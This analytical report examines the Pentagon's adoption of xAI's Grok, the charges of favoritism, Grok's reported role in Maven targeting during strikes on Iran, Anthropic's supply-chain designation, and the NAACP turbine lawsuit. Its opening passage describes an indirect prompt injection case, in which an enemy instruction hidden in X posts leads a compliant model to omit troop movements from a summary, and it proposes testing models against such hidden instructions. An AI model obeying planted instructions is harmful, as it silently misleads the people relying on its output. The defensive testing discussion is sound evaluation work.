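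The reply is much stronger if the image tool and the text models share a fault, and GSA's phrase "unsafe compliance" describes both. Grok undressed people in photographs because users asked it to in plain words, and the agency found that the model complies too easily in other cases too. On a military network, what Grok reads matters more than what employees might ask it to do. For example, an analyst might have it summarize a hundred posts from X about a border crisis, one of which contains an instruction, planted by an enemy, to leave out troop movements. An overly compliant model may obey, and the analyst would receive a fluent summary with nothing visibly wrong. The usual security controls might not detect this, because nobody would have broken into the network or stolen any data.

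SplxAI tested for roughly this weakness, though without any protections the Pentagon may have added, and GPT-4o did badly as well.

The Pentagon could settle much of the argument by giving the versions of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini on GenAI.mil the same documents, with the same hidden instructions, and counting how often each model follows them. The defense would be right, despite what happened on X, if Grok did about as well as the others, but if it did much worse even with the Pentagon's protections, the critics would be right and the images would have been an early sign of the same weakness. The department could also publish how long xAI takes to fix faults that government users report. Fixes within a day or two would suggest that xAI treats this customer differently from the women who complained on X, while delays and partial fixes would suggest that it doesn't.

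No such results are public. On the evidence available in January, the images alone were a weak reason to reject Grok for office work, but they did justify testing it thoroughly before promising a rollout date. Hegseth promised a date anyway, and the rollout took more than seven months longer than he had said. That was ample time for such tests, but the Pentagon has not said whether it used the time to run them.

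### The charge of favoritism

Hegseth announced the Pentagon's adoption of Grok at SpaceX's site, days after SpaceX had won a $739 million military launch contract. In the same speech, he praised how Musk runs a company. xAI's first Pentagon award also looked awkward because Musk had just spent months cutting other companies' federal contracts, as Mathews (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Warren's office says Musk had access to sensitive contracting data while he worked for the government.

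The launch contract is the least convincing part of this. SpaceX regularly wins such work because it has large, reliable rockets, which has no bearing on whether Grok should have been added to GenAI.mil. SpaceX and xAI were also separate companies in January, although Musk controlled both.

Several facts count against the claim that officials favored Musk over Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini was available on GenAI.mil almost nine months before Grok, and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on the same day as Grok, with the same level of security approval. The four awards of July 2025 had the same maximum value. Musk and Trump had clashed publicly by that summer, and GSA kept Grok off its testing platform for at least half a year after adding other companies' models. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to put technology from SpaceX and at least seven other companies on its classified networks, according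 to a July letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

These facts don't fully refute the charge, because xAI could have been helped onto the list even if the other companies deserved their places. The former contracting official who said xAI "came out of nowhere" was describing that kind of help. Gregory Allen, who worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy and is now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Journal in February that Grok and Claude were not "peers in performance" across everything the department needs. The instruction to display xAI's logo on USAi is minor but hard to explain on technical grounds.

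Another explanation for much of this is that xAI agreed to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of its product. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. The department was much harder on a supplier that wanted to restrict its product than on one whose product had made sexual images of children. That is a serious criticism of its priorities, but it isn't evidence of a personal favor to Musk, since any other supplier could have accepted the same terms.

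Records from the first half of 2025 could show who proposed xAI and when, and whether CDAO judged it by the same criteria as the other three companies. In March 2026, Warren also requested the department's communications with Musk and xAI about the later classified deal. The 2025 records would largely prove the charge of favoritism if they showed that someone outside CDAO had xAI added after the evaluation was over, and would largely refute it if they showed an ordinary late application, scored like the others. Without those records, favoritism remains a plausible explanation for the first award, but it is a poor explanation for Grok's place on GenAI.mil.

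## What the military did with Grok, and what dependence on it changed

Grok was part of the military's targeting software by mid-June 2026, two and a half months before Pentagon staff could use it on GenAI.mil for less dangerous work such as drafting memos. The government soon cited the targeting use in court to protect xAI from a lawsuit about air pollution.

### Grok reaches GenAI.mil

The department opened Grok on GenAI.mil on August 31, seven months later than Hegseth had promised. By then the platform had 1.7 million users, more than half of the department's staff, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The department gave mundane examples of what Grok would do there: market research for procurement staff and supply-chain management for logistics staff.

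The department has not publicly explained the delay. Officials probably did not delay Grok because of the deepfakes, since they allowed it into a targeting system in the meantime. ChatGPT had no comparable scandal and became available on the same day, which suggests a shared cause, such as the wait for security approval. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February may also have added paperwork, since Starshield AI now provides the service.

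### The agreement for classified networks

Grok got onto the classified networks much faster, under the agreement that Axios reported on February 23. Little is public about the terms apart from xAI's acceptance of "any lawful use". xAI and the Pentagon haven't disclosed whether the Pentagon required tests first, whether xAI may change the model without asking, or how much of the military's use xAI can see.

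Cameron Stanley, CDAO's head, wrote in his sworn statement in June that the military "relies on derivatives of" xAI's commercial products, according to Common Dreams. This weakens the defense that the Pentagon was buying something separate from the chatbot on X. A derivative usually keeps much of what the original model learned, including its faults, unless the developer trains them out. Stanley also said the government version had features "found in no other frontier AI model", so xAI had evidently made some changes to it.

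### Anthropic's refusal

Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, originally ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused. In the speech announcing Grok's adoption, Hegseth criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", and it later emerged that he meant Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to phase out the company's technology by the end of September, and Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued a month later.

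Such a designation is much harsher than letting a contract lapse. It can also keep other contractors from using the company's products in their military work, and it is mainly meant for suppliers that might sabotage a system or let an enemy into it. The government argued that a company that trains a model can still influence it after the military adopts it, and so could build its objections to certain operations into the model. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly while negotiating a contract, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do. The department could have bought from someone else if it found those limits unacceptable.

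In late August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

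The majority's reasoning applies at least as well to xAI, which itself blamed an unintended update for Grok's praise of Hitler. The government could answer that a deliberate refusal is worse for a commander than an accident. But a commander can't plan around a fault that the supplier hasn't noticed, as they could with an announced limit.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic and xAI alone what the department was penalizing, because Anthropic refused the terms and had no scandal like Grok's, while xAI accepted the terms and had one. Google and OpenAI also had no such scandal, and both kept their places on GenAI.mil. The department treated xAI about as well as it treated them, so the images seem not to have hurt xAI's standing with the department. Anthropic lost the department's business by insisting on limits.

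The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the Pentagon. Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department's own operations, whereas Grok's images harmed people on X, where the department was not the customer. Most buyers care more about what they may do with a product than how the supplier treats others. Critics of Grok also asked for less than what happened to Anthropic. They mostly wanted tests, disclosure or a suspension, and the department isn't known to have granted any of these.

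Excluding Anthropic also made the department's remaining suppliers more important. Stanley counted only four leading commercial models that could support national security work, and three suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. Grok was on both lists, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026).

### Two thousand targets in four days

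In the best-known sentence of his statement, Stanley described a 96-hour stretch of Operation Epic Fury, the war against Iran that Trump launched in late February, in which US forces used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets. Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk’s Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran* called this the first explicit acknowledgment by a senior American official that the military had used a chatbot in strikes on Iran.

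Reports differ on what Stanley credited with making the strikes possible. In its memorandum, the Justice Department wrote that it was Grok, working through Maven, but that wording is the lawyers' own and comes before the quotation from Stanley begins. Arab News, in a story from the news agency AFP, quoted the same passage as a statement about Maven. Grok is only one component of Maven, so crediting Maven is a much weaker claim about Grok. Stanley did go on to praise the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model", so he credited Grok with at least some contribution.

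The dates raise doubts about how large that contribution was. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) placed the 96 hours in the first four days of the war, and Axios had reported the classified agreement only days before the war began. If Grok entered Maven under that agreement, engineers had very little time to install it and users had very little time to learn it. xAI had announced plans for classified work in December, so the work could have started earlier. But Claude had been in Maven first, and the phase-out Trump ordered had months to run, so Claude may well have done much of the language work behind those strikes.

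Stanley did not explain how the military used Grok in combat. He wrote that Maven uses it for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", which covers tasks with very different risks. In targeting, a language model might summarize intelligence reports about a building, suggest which available weapon suits it, or draft the paperwork for a commander to sign. An error in the summary could lead the military to kill the wrong people, while an error in the paperwork might only cause a delay. Stanley also reported that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words, on the top-secret network every day. That figure shows heavy use of AI, but not how much of it was for choosing targets.

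The statement is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by June and that the Pentagon's AI chief considered it useful for targeting. It doesn't establish that Grok chose any target, and Grok certainly didn't launch anything, although some headlines said it fired missiles. Stanley also had reason to emphasize Grok's importance because he wanted the court to dismiss a case against its maker.

xAI went further on October 12, when it told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) noted that the company cited the statements already filed in the lower court. Its claim is therefore not independent confirmation.

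### Who checked the targets

Little is public about how people reviewed what Grok produced. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Careful checking could still be possible at that pace, because many teams can work at the same time and planners can prepare and check a list of targets long before a war. The pace would be much more worrying if Grok had helped find or change the targets during those four days, but Stanley's account doesn't make clear whether it did.

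*Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (Sunil, 2026) reports that US military investigators believe American forces were probably responsible for a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed at least 175 people, mostly children. Analysts attribute the strike partly to AI-driven targeting and partly to people who failed to check whether the target maps were up to date. No public evidence connects Grok with this strike. But if the analysts are right, requiring a person to approve each target is not enough, because that person also needs time and a reason to question the data.

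Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, has proposed a bill that would keep human commanders in control of life-and-death decisions and ban AI from nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The last two bans resemble the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. If Congress passed them, they would apply to every supplier's model, and the Pentagon could no longer object that a private company was making military policy.

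### The turbines in Southaven

Six senators, and Warren separately, had asked the Pentagon about Grok in writing and received no public answer. An official disclosed the strikes in a sworn statement to a judge in an air pollution case, who had not asked for one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, stressed that the official did so to keep a data center running, not to inform the public.

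xAI trains and runs Grok in data centers on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi. Instead of waiting for the electric grid to supply enough power, it brought gas turbines on trailers to Southaven, Mississippi. It had 18 there in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By October the lawsuit concerned 69, as Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, reported.

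The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April over the first 27 turbines. It alleges that they can emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides near tens of thousands of people. The Clean Air Act normally requires a new power plant of this size to have a permit and the best available pollution controls. Mississippi regulators had decided that xAI needed no permit because the turbines were mobile and temporary, which state rules define as up to 12 months. They later let xAI run some of the turbines for another five months.

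xAI disputes that the turbines have harmed anyone. It told the appeals court that monitoring and modeling show no violations of air quality standards, that it had already removed nearly a dozen turbines, and that it was switching to permanent turbines, for which the state has issued permits.

The NAACP wants penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation, payable to the US Treasury. At one penalty per day, a full year would cost about $45 million, which xAI could easily afford. The serious threat is the other request, an order to stop the turbines until they have permits.

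| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 14 | The NAACP sues xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech |
| May 6 | It asks the court to stop the turbines while the case proceeds |
| June 15 | xAI and the Justice Department separately ask the judge to dismiss the case |
| September 18 | The government appeals, treating the lack of a ruling as a refusal |
| October 19 | Judge Debra Brown lets the government join the case but not end it |
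| October 23 | The government asks her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection |
| October 30 | She rejects xAI's own request for dismissal |

### The government's argument

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters and lets the federal government join such a suit at any time. The Justice Department argued that joining would make the government a plaintiff. Under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant has filed an answer, and xAI had not yet filed one. The department concluded that it could join the suit and immediately end it, even if the NAACP objected.

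The department based this argument on the Constitution, which gives the president the power to enforce federal law. The penalties would go to the Treasury, so in the department's view the NAACP was doing the government's work against the government's wishes. Several Supreme Court justices have raised similar doubts about citizen suits.

The government wanted the case dismissed for national security reasons, but its legal argument didn't depend on them. The Justice Department told the judge that she could not review its reasons for seeking dismissal. If that is correct, an administration could end a citizen suit against any polluter, whether or not the military needed the polluter's products. In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, the NAACP's lawyers accused the department of arguing that xAI may break the law solely because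 the administration says so.

Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, identified the main legal weakness in the government's position. Congress had already given the government a way to displace a citizen suit, by prosecuting the polluter itself, but neither the federal government nor Mississippi had done so. The government relied on a precedent about fraud suits, which the fraud law expressly allows it to dismiss, but the Clean Air Act contains no such provision.

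The security claim also has gaps. Stanley mainly warned that without the power plant, xAI would lose capacity to train and develop future versions of Grok. The copy of Grok inside Maven works on the Pentagon's top-secret network and probably doesn't run on computers in Southaven, so stopping the turbines would probably not have switched it off. Still, a military model without upgrades would soon fall behind, and xAI claimed that Grok itself "would effectively cease to function".

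xAI also told the appeals court that the Southaven site supports Claude and Gemini. Part of the electricity therefore goes to rival companies' models, and if power ran short, xAI could presumably cut those customers off before the military. That might break its contracts and cost it a great deal of money, but it would be a commercial loss and not a military one. The government was also defending the power supply of a model whose maker it had labeled a supply-chain risk.

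### What the judge decided

Brown's October 19 order let the government take part in the suit but not end it. She reasoned that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state authorities choose not to enforce the law. The appeals court also refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later the government tried again with a formal complaint, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported.

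On October 30, Brown ruled that the NAACP was entitled to sue, that citizen suits do not take over the president's powers, and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. The last point is the most damaging for xAI, because its main argument for needing no permit was that the turbines were mobile. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

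The government may do better on appeal. In a 2024 case about another polluter, eight judges of the same appeals court voiced concern that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven others disagreed, partly because the government had supported that suit, but it opposes this one.

The intervention may also have helped xAI by delaying the case. Brown had scheduled a hearing on stopping the turbines for August 24, but it still hadn't been held by mid-October, though the government's requests may not have caused the delay. xAI intends to replace the turbines anyway, so each month of delay brings it closer to the point where none of them are left to shut down.

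### A customer with something to lose

In January, the Pentagon could have told xAI to fix its safety problems or lose the business. By June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley, had sworn that the military's ability to carry out its mission would suffer if anything hindered xAI from improving Grok. After that, a threat to remove Grok over a safety failure would be less believable, and xAI's lawyers could quote the sworn statement to the department.

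In a national security memorandum of June 5, Trump complained that earlier administrations had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Ten days later, the Justice Department told the court that restricting one vendor's electricity would threaten national security. By Stanley's own count, at least two other models were suitable for the most sensitive networks. Either the military could have switched to one of them and Stanley overstated the danger, or switching is so difficult that having several suppliers protects it less than Hegseth had suggested.

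The government probably had reasons besides military dependence for supporting xAI. The Justice Department also cited Trump's orders to expand energy production and American AI, and Mississippi's governor had asked it to intervene. An administration with these priorities might have defended another AI company's power plant. In September, the department also backed X's challenge to a European fine over checkmarks, in which the military had no obvious stake.

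The government isn't known to have used the same argument against anyone suing over Grok's images, and it would be harder to make in those cases. The right to join a suit at any time comes from the Clean Air Act, while Virginia and Oregon are suing on their own authority. A court could also restrict Grok's editing of photographs on X without affecting Maven. But if a court threatened to suspend Grok entirely, or to impose damages large enough to slow its development, xAI could argue that the order would hinder the military, and it already has a sworn Pentagon statement to support this.
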